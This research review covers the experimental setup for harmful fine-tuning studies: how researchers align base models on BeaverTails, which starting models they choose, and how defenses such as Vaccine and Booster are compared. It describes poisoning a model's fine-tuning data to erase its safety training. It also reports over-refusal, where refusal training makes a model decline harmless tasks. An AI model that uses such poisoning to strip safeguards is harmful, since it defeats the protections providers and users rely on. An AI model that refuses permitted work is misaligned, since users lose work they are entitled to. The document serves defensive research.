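# Aligning small base models in-house for harmful fine-tuning experiments

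## What the alignment stage is and what it stands in for

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a language model on data that contains harmful questions paired with harmful answers. It weakens the safety behavior that the developer trained into the model, and a small number of examples can be enough. Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2023, and testing one requires a safe model to attack. Researchers often make this model themselves by taking a small model with no safety training and briefly training it on safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset.

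That brief training, the in-house alignment stage, stands in for the safety work behind a released chat model. The safety work takes a developer months and, in the best-documented case, used more than a thousand times as many examples.

### How a model gets its safety behavior

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023, *Llama 2*). A model that has had only this training is called a base model. A common example is Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. A base model continues the text it is given. It may answer a question about picking locks, or it may continue with more questions about locks, because nobody has yet trained it to treat a question as a request.

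In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make each answer more probable given its prompt. Safety training can take this form, with a dangerous request as the prompt and a refusal or sound advice as the answer.

Preference training works from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to a prompt $x$ and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model $r$, then learns to score the chosen answer $y_c$ above the rejected answer $y_r$ by minimizing

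$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. As *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) explains, it trains directly on triplets of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and holds the model close to a frozen reference copy of itself. In both methods the bad answer takes part in the training. In SFT the model sees only the good one.

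Changing all 7 billion weights takes a lot of compute, so academic groups mostly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed. It adds a product $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$ and trains only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The small matrices together form an adapter, which a researcher can keep separate or permanently add into the model.

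### The service that the experiment imitates

Companies such as OpenAI sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a model on them, and the customer uses the result through the company's servers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) describes this as a two-stage pipeline. First the company aligns a pretrained model on its own safety data, by SFT or preference training. Then it fine-tunes the aligned model on the customer's examples.

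In this setting, the customer controls only the data, while the provider picks the algorithm, the learning rate and the number of passes. Some customers may attack on purpose. In the survey's scenario, a customer poisons a model, prompts it for harmful output and leaves the provider legally responsible for what its servers produced. Other customers collected data with harmful material in it and could not filter it out. Huang and colleagues think this innocent case is more common, though the deliberate case might shut a service down.

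According to the survey, providers usually don't repeat the safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job because the alignment data is large, which makes repeating the training for every request too expensive, and because fresh safety training can spoil what the customer paid for. An alignment-stage defense instead changes the original safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage, and the provider pays for it only once. Other defenses act during the customer's fine-tuning or repair the model afterward. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), an early alignment-stage defense, disturbs the model's internal representations during alignment so that the model learns to give safe answers despite the disturbance.

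A researcher testing a defense of this kind has to run the alignment stage themselves, because a downloaded chat model has already been through it. The comparison also needs an undefended baseline, which is the same starting model with ordinary SFT alignment and ordinary user fine-tuning.

### BeaverTails

The safety data in these experiments usually comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a Peking University project. Its prompts are drawn from earlier red-team datasets, which are collections of questions people wrote to provoke a model into bad behavior. Where the source was a dialogue, Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question. The average prompt is under 14 words long.

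Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, wrote the answers. Ji and colleagues tested the model and found its safety poor. They sampled several answers per question at a high temperature (1.5), which makes output more varied and erratic. A team of over 70 crowdworkers then checked the question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about law or safety. A pair counts as safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14. In a second step, the workers ranked the answers to each question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

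The larger release holds 333,963 labeled pairs, 44.64% of them labeled safe. This total counts repeated judgments of the same pair. There are 99,734 distinct pairs on 16,851 distinct prompts, and each pair has an average of 3.34 annotations. Workers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, so the data that later papers treat as ground truth is fairly noisy.

In BeaverTails, the label "safe" applies to a question and answer together, and an answer doesn't have to be a refusal to receive it. The annotation guide's examples of safe answers include a list of slang abbreviations for someone who asked for four-letter slang. They also include an answer that confuses the events of January 6, 2021 with an election in Ukraine, because the error doesn't involve safety, law or morals. The guide ranks advice and legal facts above a bare refusal for harmlessness. A model trained on the safe split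 therefore learns to imitate the more harmless outputs of Alpaca-7B, which include both refusals and ordinary, occasionally wrong, answers.

Ji and colleagues also used their labels to train a moderation classifier that judges whether a question and its answer, taken together, are harmful. They gave 140 red-team prompts to four models and compared the classifier's judgments of the answers with those of GPT-4 and human annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more closely than the classifier did, and all three disagreed more about the two Alpaca models than about the better-aligned Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. This is a problem for harmful fine-tuning experiments because a model that has just lost its safety training resembles the Alpaca models.

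### What the experiments measure

The main metric is the harmful score, the percentage of a model's answers to harmful test prompts that the classifier flags as harmful, so lower is better. The starting harmful score is the aligned model's score before any user fine-tuning. Fine-tune accuracy is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the user's own task, and it shows whether the service is still worth buying with a defense in place. The poison ratio, $p$, is the share of harmful examples in the user's data, and $p = 0$ means clean fine-tuning.

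The default experiment in *Vaccine* combines these. The user's data has 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2, a set of movie-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. At $p = 0.1$, 100 of the examples are unsafe pairs from BeaverTails. After training, Huang and colleagues tested the model on 500 unseen BeaverTails instructions. The undefended baseline, built on Llama-2-7B, had a harmful score of 55.2% (276 of 500 answers flagged) and a fine-tune accuracy of 94.4%. *Vaccine* lowered the harmful score to 48.2% and the accuracy to 93.8%.

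Even in the clean run, with no harmful data, the undefended baseline failed the test on 48.6% of its answers. Adding 100 harmful examples raised that rate by 6.6 points. Few people would call a chat model aligned if it failed that often in the clean run.

BeaverTails also supplies the safe answers for the alignment, the unsafe answers for the attack, the questions for the test, and the labels for the classifier. The in-house alignment stage and the attack therefore both train the model on the same kind of question used in the test. The result does not reflect attack styles missing from the dataset.

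### What a developer does instead

Llama-2-chat is Meta's released chat version of the base model above, after instruction, preference and safety training. Touvron and colleagues documented that training in unusual detail. Meta began with SFT, first on public instruction data and then on 27,540 annotations it had commissioned. Preference training followed, on 1,418,091 of Meta's own comparisons plus about 1.5 million from public datasets. Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It went through five successive RLHF versions. Early versions used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and then trains on the one that the reward model scores highest. The last version added PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70B model and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers,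 so Llama-2-7B-chat gets some of its behavior from the 70B model.

This process included separate safety training. Annotators wrote adversarial prompts that varied in risk topic and attack style. The styles included role play, false premises, deliberate misspelling and languages other than English. Annotators also wrote safe answers for SFT. Safety RLHF came next, followed by context distillation, in which the model answered a dangerous prompt preceded by an instruction to be responsible, then trained on the prompt and its safer answer without that instruction. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, red-teamed successive versions, and their findings were used in further training. On the 7B model, the number of successful attack prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

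In favor of the in-house shortcut, the Llama 2 team noticed early on that the model generalized quickly from safe demonstrations and often wrote fuller safe answers than the annotators did. After a few thousand demonstrations, the team stopped collecting them and moved entirely to RLHF, partly because it might make the model more robust to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). An in-house stage also contains roughly a few thousand SFT examples, so it reproduces the first part of Meta's safety work but omits the RLHF that Meta added for nuance and robustness.

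Developers have since added much more. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a safety set of about 135,000 SFT samples, a third of them in English and the rest translated into six other languages. The responses are synthetic, and each follows a written policy matched to its prompt. In them, the model reasons about the safety guidelines before answering. Reinforcement learning follows, with safety as one of many environments, and then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. For the next model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports largely the same safety data, with additions on demographic bias and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks.

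The in-house row below uses the run that Huang and colleagues carried out for their survey.

| | Number of examples | Kinds of training | Range of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house alignment stage | 1,000 safe pairs | SFT with LoRA | Single questions from BeaverTails |
| Llama-2-chat | 27,540 SFT annotations; 1,418,091 Meta comparisons | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO, context distillation | General and adversarial prompts, many attack styles, multi-turn dialogues |
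| Nemotron 3 Ultra | About 135,000 safety SFT samples, beside millions for other skills | SFT, reinforcement learning, distillation from specialist teachers | Safety prompts from diverse sources in seven languages, plus chat, code, mathematics and tool use |

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, can help show how much the later stages contribute, because its developers released the model after each stage. For the 7B reasoning version, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 2.27 million SFT prompts, roughly 90,000 of them on safety, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the share of unsafe answers after each stage on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. The base model's rate was 39.0%. SFT reduced it to 3.0% in the ordinary instruct version and 8.9% in the reasoning version. DPO then raised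 the rate in both, and the finished models ended at 3.9% and 7.6%. The stages differ in both data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. Still, SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement on this test, which is encouraging for experiments whose alignment stage consists of SFT alone.

But these rates were measured before any attack. Two models can both start at 4% and differ widely in how many harmful examples it takes to undo their safety training, so the substitute may change the measured damage. A small amount of safety training might fail sooner than a developer's, which would exaggerate the attack and leave a defense more to repair. It might also leave the model so unsafe at the outset that the attack can do little further damage, and the 48.6% in the clean run may be a sign of this. It is also unclear whether results from such a model carry over to frontier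 models, whose developers train them for far longer and often in ways that outsiders cannot see or reproduce.

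## Choosing the starting model

The starting model for a harmful fine-tuning experiment determines how much safety training the attack has to undo and whether anyone outside the developer knows what that training consisted of. Researchers have used four starting points.

### Four starting points

Some researchers align a base model such as Llama-2-7B themselves, which lets them choose the safety examples and how many to use, change the training objective, or skip alignment altogether. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, attacked Llama-2-7B with and without an in-house alignment stage of 2,000 safe examples. After clean fine-tuning, the harmful score was 1.0% with the stage and 70.7% without it. At a poison ratio of 0.1, the scores were 30.9% and 79.8%. At 0.4, they were 79.2% and 81.0%, so alignment had almost no remaining effect. The two models differ only in the alignment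 stage, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of that stage and how quickly it shrinks as the poison ratio rises.

We can learn less about commercial products from a base model aligned in-house, because it has had no preference training or general instruction tuning. Its description can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues describe a Llama-2-7B aligned on BeaverTails data, and so does *Vaccine*. But Liu and colleagues drew their safe examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails, and their clean score of 1.0% is far below the 48.6% in the default run of *Vaccine*.

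Other researchers attack a released chat model as it is. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used four instruct models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, it scaled the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill time". Depending on the layer, scaling up made these refusals more or less common. These results describe refusal behavior that a developer shipped, but nobody outside the developer can remove the safety training from such a model or vary its amount. The standard attack also barely affects some released models (3.2% for the undefended Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), which leaves a defense little to improve.

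Researchers can also align a released instruct model further in-house. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen-3.5 models on 5,000 safe BeaverTails pairs before attacking them. This let them compare alignment-stage defenses with defenses that act during fine-tuning, all on capable recent models. But each model then has two rounds of safety training, and researchers can't tell from the harmful score which round's effects the attack undid. The extra round may also have altered the effects of the developer's safety training before the attack began.

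Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, wanted a model close to a chat model, but with safety data they could change. Most released instruct models already have safety training, and their developers don't publish the pipeline, so the team built an imitation. They trained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general instruction dataset, mixed with Llama-2-7B-chat's answers to 7,774 BeaverTails prompts. Without those answers, the model follows instructions but has had no dedicated safety training. Its starting harmful score was 63.3%, compared with 3.3% for the version trained with all the answers, and the two versions were about equally useful.

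This method separates safety data from general instruction tuning, which aligning a base model only on BeaverTails cannot do. But the imitation model learns only from Llama-2-7B-chat's responses to one set of prompts. Llama-2-7B-chat's own refusals also come from preference training, so they may be harder to remove than the imitation's, even when the wording is the same.

### The argument for an unaligned start

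Huang and colleagues make the fullest case for starting from an unaligned model, partly in an appendix whose answers they describe as personal opinion. They are also justifying their own practice, since four defenses from their group (Vaccine, Booster, Lisa and Antidote) start from unaligned models. They write that other research primarily uses aligned models, but their list of defenses through February 2026 is more evenly split, with 20 starting from aligned models, 17 from unaligned models and one unspecified.

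The main concern is that a researcher who downloads Llama-2-7B-chat can't know every step Meta took to produce it. A defense may succeed on that model only because of one of those steps, and could fail on a model trained differently. For example, a developer might have trained on the public red-team prompts that BeaverTails takes its questions from. A researcher who runs the alignment stage knows exactly what went into it.

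They also argue that every provider has to align its model at some point, and that starting from an unaligned model shows that an alignment-stage defense can be part of that process.

The choice also affects what they can measure. Alignment loss is the model's loss on the safety examples used to align it. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B until this loss was almost zero, then attacked it with increasing shares of harmful data. The loss rose with the harmful share. In an unaligned model, it started high and stayed there. They also measured how far the attack moved the model's hidden embeddings (the outputs of its attention layers) on the same examples, and this drift grew with the harmful share too. They took both results as a sign that the model was forgetting its alignment, and designed *Vaccine* in response. Nobody outside Meta can measure the same loss for Llama-2-7B-chat, because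 Meta has not published the safety data.

Huang and colleagues rank RLHF first as an alignment method, SFT of all the weights second and SFT with LoRA last. They write that research based on RLHF would be more practical and would interest more people. The obstacle is that RLHF needs far more GPU capacity and training time. Liu and colleagues likewise explain that they used SFT because RLHF needs more computing resources. It usually keeps several models in memory at once, such as a reward model alongside the model being trained.

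### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest for defenses that rewrite the alignment objective itself. *Vaccine* solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} f_{\epsilon}(w),$$

where $w$ is the model's weights and $f_{\epsilon}(w)$ is the loss on the alignment data with a disturbance $\epsilon$, of size at most $\rho$, in the hidden embeddings. Without an alignment stage, there is no such loss to minimize.

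The same holds for the hybrid of *Vaccine* and Booster that Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built on Llama-2-7B. Each of their alignment steps follows the gradient

$$g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h).$$

Here $g_s$ is the gradient on safe answers under *Vaccine*'s disturbance, and $g_h$ and $\tilde g_h$ are the gradients on harmful answers before and after a small simulated attack. The added term, from *Booster*, steers the model toward weights from which an attack makes slow progress, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each step takes about four forward and backward passes instead of one, but only during alignment. Akram and colleagues tested only ten prompts, with one run per configuration, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the hybrid works.

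Control of the alignment stage also lets researchers take a defense apart. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, first align a base model in a way that keeps the gradients from harmful examples small. During user fine-tuning they then give each example $(x, y)$ a weight based on

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)},$$

which compares the model's probability of the user's answer $y$ with its probability of a stock refusal $y_r$. A harmful example should get a low value and so a small weight, but only if alignment has already made refusal likely. On Llama-2-7B with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and a poison ratio of 0.2, the undefended baseline had a harmful score of 23.9%. The changed alignment alone lowered it to 13.0%, and the weighting lowered it further, to 4.4%. A last addition to the alignment stage, which trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated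 attack, brought it to 1.2%.

Still, an alignment-stage defense doesn't have to start from scratch. Huang and colleagues list RepNoise and TAR in this category, and both start from aligned models. In simplified form, TAR solves

$$\min_w\ \tilde f(w) - \lambda\, h\big(w-\alpha\nabla h(w)\big).$$

The term $\tilde f$ preserves the model's ability to answer harmless questions, and $h$ is the model's loss on harmful answers, measured here after one simulated attack step of size $\alpha$. No term rewards safe answers to harmful questions, so TAR relies on a starting model that already gives them. RepNoise and TAR were designed for developers who publish their weights, which lets attackers run the fine-tuning themselves. Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone can defend a model in that setting, but the two methods show that hardening can be an extra stage applied to a finished chat model.

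Huang and colleagues say that an aligned model is simpler to use for defenses that act during or after fine-tuning. The defenses they list mostly fit this advice. Among those that act during fine-tuning, 12 of the 16 with a stated starting model use an aligned one, as do five of the nine that act afterward. Eight of the 11 alignment-stage defenses start from unaligned models, including one for image generators.

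Lisa and Antidote are exceptions because neither changes the alignment stage. Lisa alternates between safety data and the user's data during fine-tuning, and Antidote removes harmful weights afterward. Huang and colleagues still list both as starting from unaligned models. The worry about unknown training steps would apply to them too, and a shared starting point makes one group's papers easier to compare. But neither method requires an unaligned model, and Zhang and colleagues have since run both on released instruct models.

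If the defended model and the undefended baseline start from the same chat model, they share the developer's unknown training steps, so the difference in their scores still comes from the defense. Those steps become a risk when researchers generalize from that model to others. Testing chat models from several developers reduces this risk. In-house alignment carries a similar risk, because a defense may succeed only because the safety training was short, or because the training data came from the same dataset as the attack and test data. These facts can distort the result even though the researcher knows them.

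Nor does the lack of a developer's safety data rule out every measurement of forgetting. Entesari and Fazlyab take a set of safe answers and calculate how much less probable each has become since user fine-tuning began:

$$\Delta\ell_i(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i) + \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before user fine-tuning and $\theta$ is the model after it. A positive value means that the safe answer $y_i$ has become less likely. They used answers on which they had just trained the model, but the formula also works for a chat model used as released. In that case, the chat model's own refusals, like those Hsiung and colleagues collected, would probably be better reference answers than ones written by Alpaca-7B.

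### The case for a released chat model

Providers offer customers models that have already been through full post-training, and attackers target these models. A fine-tuning service has no reason to sell access to a base model fine-tuned on a thousand safety examples. A defense that works only on such a model is of little use to a provider, even if the experiment is well controlled.

Huang and colleagues' ranking of alignment methods also supports starting from a released chat model, since they rank LoRA-based SFT last and in-house alignment usually relies on it. Llama-2-7B-chat is free to download and has had preference training on a scale that no university group could afford. For a defense that doesn't change the alignment stage, this seems to matter more than the unknown details of Meta's process.

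The starting model can also change how good a defense looks. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the defense Lisa from a base model and from an aligned one. Averaged over five poison ratios, an undefended chat model had a harmful score of 21.5%. Lisa did worse than that from the base model (26.3%) and better from the aligned one (14.5%). Only the aligned version is a fair comparison, because the undefended model was also a chat model. The base version scored 26.4% even with no harmful data, against 2.4% for the aligned version, so the attack can't have caused most of the base version's failures.

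Some released models also come with a better record of their training. Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, so a researcher can attack both the SFT version and the finished version and compare the damage. This removes some of the uncertainty about a chat model's history without requiring the researcher to redo the developer's training.

### Defenses that need two versions of a model

A few defenses need more than one set of weights. As Huang and colleagues describe it, Safe LoRA subtracts the weights of Llama-2-7B from those of Llama-2-7B-chat, treats the difference as a safety subspace, and projects the user's fine-tuning update onto it. Resta adds a difference of this kind to the fine-tuned model as a "safety vector".

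AsFT uses the difference during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues define the alignment direction as

$$d_{\text{aligned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

and split each LoRA update $\Delta W$ into a part along this direction and a remainder, $C^{\perp}\Delta W$. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C^{\perp}\Delta W\|,$$

so the model pays a penalty for moving in any direction other than the one in which its developer moved it.

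They offer two pieces of evidence for this. First, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and compared the change in its weights with the alignment direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.0006, against 0.0085 for random directions. Both values are close to zero, so almost any update is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and the small gap is weak support for the claim that the remainder is especially harmful. Second, and more convincingly, they pushed the weights along each direction and found that the model stayed safe over a much longer distance along the alignment direction than along the harmful one.

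A team that aligns a base model in-house can also subtract the base weights from the aligned weights, but the difference reflects only a brief course of SFT, and with LoRA at rank 8, it has a rank of at most 8 in each weight matrix. Yang and colleagues want the difference between a developer's aligned and base models because it contains the developer's full alignment effort. However, the difference between Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-7B includes everything Meta did to make the model helpful and conversational, so calling it a safety direction overstates how specific it is to safety. An outsider can compute this kind of difference only if the developer has published both versions, while a provider has both for its own models.

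### Reading the checkpoint name

Papers use the word "base" inconsistently, so it doesn't reliably identify the kind of model they started from. In Huang and colleagues' list, the "base model type" column includes the entry "aligned", because "base" there just means the starting model. Entesari and Fazlyab write of a "base instruct model". Liu and colleagues call all four of their models pre-trained, but one is Vicuna-7B, a chat model made by fine-tuning Llama on conversations with ChatGPT. Their references don't help identify the models, since they cite Google's PaLM 2 report for Vicuna and the Mistral 7B paper for Qwen2.

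Within one generation of models, suffixes help distinguish instruct models from base models. Yang and colleagues used Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, so Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B in *Antibody*, named without suffixes, are probably base models. But Entesari and Fazlyab identify Qwen-3.5-9B as an instruct model, although its name has no suffix.

| Source | Starting model | Safety training before the attack |
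|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine*, Booster, Lisa and Antidote, as listed by Huang and colleagues | Unaligned models, such as Llama-2-7B | In-house |
| RepNoise, TAR and Safe LoRA, as listed by Huang and colleagues | Aligned models, such as Llama-2-7B-chat | The developer's |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2-7B | In-house, on top of chat training for Vicuna |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, with repeats on Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | UltraChat plus answers copied from Llama-2-7B-chat |
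| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | In-house |
| Akram and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | In-house |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-It, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | The developer's |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | The developer's |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3.5-9B, Qwen-3.5-4B | The developer's, then in-house |

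With the same in-house alignment and attack, the starting model can affect the harmful score more than the defense does. In Liu and colleagues' experiments at a poison ratio of 0.1, the undefended harmful score was 68.3% for Gemma-2-2B, 30.9% for Llama2-7B, 11.6% for Vicuna-7B and 2.6% for Qwen2-7B. Vicuna's earlier chat training may explain part of its low score, but Qwen2's was even lower. Liu and colleagues' defense reduced the harmful score by almost 43 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B and by 0.2 on Qwen2-7B.

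## Training the aligned model: data, settings and adapters

A team that starts from a base model has to choose the safe examples, how long to train on them, and what to do with the adapter afterward. Many teams copy these choices from two 2024 papers by the same Georgia Tech group, though the papers use different data and settings.

### Two recipes from 2024

The older recipe comes from *Vaccine*. The code Huang and colleagues released for it runs alignment first, then user fine-tuning on 1,000 examples as a separate job.

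To align the model, Huang and colleagues used 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank 8 on the attention modules for 50 epochs (passes through the data), with a batch size of 5 and a learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, of 0.001. For user fine-tuning, they cut the learning rate to 0.00001 and trained for 20 epochs. They report that a higher rate during user fine-tuning made the model more harmful without improving its accuracy on the user's task.

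*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) kept the learning rate and epochs of the user fine-tuning but aligned the model differently, using 5,000 examples, rank 32, 20 epochs, a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 0.0005. With these settings, ordinary SFT alignment took 0.54 hours and user fine-tuning took 0.10 hours.

Two 2026 papers still use most of the *Booster* settings. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues kept the rank, both learning rates and the number of epochs, but raised the batch size to 16 (10 for Gemma-2-9B, because of memory limits). Entesari and Fazlyab kept the rank, learning rates and batch size, but aligned their undefended baseline for only 3 epochs. The user learning rate of 0.00001, chosen for Llama-2-7B in early 2024, was still being used on Qwen-3.5-9B in September 2026.

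The table shows each paper's undefended baseline, with SST2 as the user's task. A step is one weight update, so 5,000 examples in batches of 10 take 500 steps per epoch.

| Source | Alignment data | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size | Alignment steps | User fine-tuning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | 2,000 safe answers | 50 | 0.001 | 5 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| *Booster* | 5,000 refusals | 20 | 0.0005 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
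| Nguyen and colleagues | 4,972 refusals | 20 | 0.0005 | 16 | About 6,200 | About 1,300 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 5,000 safe answers | 3 | 0.0005 | 10 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Entesari and Fazlyab gave Vaccine and Booster 20 epochs of alignment to match the original papers' recipes, although the original Vaccine recipe was 50 epochs at twice the learning rate. This was almost seven times as much alignment training as the baseline had. Models trained with either defense were often more harmful than the baseline, and the longer training on BeaverTails answers may be part of the reason. A fair test of an alignment-stage defense would give the baseline the same number of epochs.

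The documentation for the older recipe also contains contradictions. The appendix of *Vaccine* gives 2,000 alignment examples, while the later survey by Huang and colleagues gives 1,000 for results it credits to *Vaccine*. For the math task GSM8K, the main text of *Vaccine* lists 5,000 examples and the appendix lists 4,000.

### Training until the loss is almost zero

Huang and colleagues' only criterion for choosing the *Vaccine* settings was that the loss on the alignment examples should be close to zero, around 0.01, by the end of alignment. They found that training easily got stuck at a high loss with a lower learning rate or a larger batch, which explains the unusual combination of a high learning rate, a tiny batch and 50 epochs. The survey repeats the criterion but doesn't explain why the loss has to be so low. One benefit is that any later rise is easy to interpret as forgetting.

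They recorded this loss at the first and last steps of user fine-tuning, for several strengths of the Vaccine disturbance. With the disturbance near zero, which is close to ordinary SFT, the loss rose from 0.0040 at the first step to 0.0437 at the last.

These numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. Training code normally averages the loss over tokens,

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

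where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each correct token. If the reported loss is such an average, a loss of 0.0040 means a typical probability of $e^{-0.0040}$, or 99.6%, per token. For an answer of 50 tokens with this loss, the model would reproduce the entire answer word for word about 82% of the time. That is close to memorization.

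At a loss of 0.0437, the probability per token is still 95.7%, although the chance of reproducing all 50 tokens falls to about 11%. Even after the attack, the model predicts its alignment examples quite well, yet it gave harmful answers to more than half of the unseen test prompts. A low alignment loss is evidence that the model has learned its training answers, but only weak evidence that it will answer new questions safely.

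### From safe answers to refusals

The recipes also differ in the responses they train the model to give. *Vaccine* trains on BeaverTails answers that annotators labeled safe, many of which engage with the question. Its appendix illustrates the format with a refusal ("I can't answer this question for you"), which makes the data seem more uniform than it is.

The refusals came from another defense, RepNoise, which needs a safe answer for every harmful question. BeaverTails doesn't reliably provide one. In *Representation Noising* (May 2024), which introduced RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues kept only the unsafe questions with unsafe answers. They had Llama-2-7B-chat write a new response to each question and used a harmfulness classifier to check that the response was safe. They used the resulting 18,106 samples both to train the defense and to attack it. The safe responses are now usually called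 BeaverTails-refusal, though they also accepted explanations of why an answer would be harmful.

Huang and colleagues switched to the RepNoise data in *Booster*, about four months later. They don't explain why, but Booster simulates an attack during alignment, so it requires harmful answers as well as safe ones, and the RepNoise data has both. They were also comparing Booster with RepNoise, so using the same data was convenient. Nguyen and colleagues adopted a filtered version of the set in 2026. Entesari and Fazlyab went back to BeaverTails pairs labeled safe, so you can't tell from a paper's date which kind of data it uses.

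Sample outputs from the two papers show the difference in style, though they come from models after alignment and attack, not from the training data. *Vaccine* includes a prompt about the scariest way to discipline a pet dog. The answer from the model aligned with Vaccine was to use positive reinforcement, "such as praising and providing treats". The classifier correctly marked this harmless, although it makes little sense as a reply. *Booster* includes a prompt about how deep to bury a body so that a search dog won't find it. The answer from the model aligned with Booster began, "As a responsible and ethical AI language model, I must strongly advise against", and later included advice to report a death to the authorities.

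Safe answers to dangerous questions vary, so a model trained on them learns to respond harmlessly but has no simple rule to follow. Refusals are much more alike, so the model can learn one response to nearly all dangerous questions. This is a likely reason why the undefended baseline's harmful score after clean fine-tuning was 48.6% in *Vaccine* and only 1.3% in *Booster*, although the settings also differed.

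Training on refusals can reduce accuracy on harmless tasks. After clean fine-tuning on SST2, the undefended baseline in *Booster* classified only 81.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with 94.2% in *Vaccine*. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had over-fitted to the alignment data and was refusing harmless questions. Consistent with this, accuracy rose to 91.7% when 5% of the user's data was harmful. Those fifty examples of compliance with harmful requests may have been enough to make the model refuse less often.

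This over-refusal can make a defense look better than it is. Averaged over five poison ratios, Booster beat the undefended baseline by 2.64 points of fine-tune accuracy, but 2.27 of those points came from the clean run, because the baseline had learned to refuse too much. With any harmful data present, the two methods were within 0.7 points of each other.

The refusal data also weakens the main argument for in-house alignment, because Llama-2-7B-chat generated the refusals. The researcher can read every example, but can't tell how Meta's training led the model to produce it.

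The same questions can also appear in more than one part of the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues observed, as Qi and colleagues had earlier, that the alignment, attack and test splits of the RepNoise data overlap. They therefore built separate sets of 4,972 alignment samples, 4,986 harmful samples for the attack and 699 test questions. Overlap matters more than usual here because the model nearly memorizes its alignment answers, so it can pass a test question it saw during alignment by reciting the answer.

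### One template and no general instructions

Huang and colleagues put every example into a template from Alpaca, which begins "Below is an instruction that describes a task" and has labeled spaces for an instruction, an optional input and the response. For SST2, the instruction asks for only "positive" or "negative", the input is the review, and the response is one of those words. For alignment, the instruction is the harmful question and the response is the safe answer. They used the same template for alignment, user fine-tuning and testing in *Booster*, and Nguyen and colleagues also used it for their tasks.

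A shared template avoids testing the model in a format it has never seen. It may also help the attack, because the harmful examples use the same format in which the model learned to be safe and will later be tested. Nguyen and colleagues describe an existing defense, PTST, that instead fine-tunes the model under a general system prompt and adds a safety prompt only when the model is in use. A provider could do the same, so the shared template is one of the less favorable conditions for the defender.

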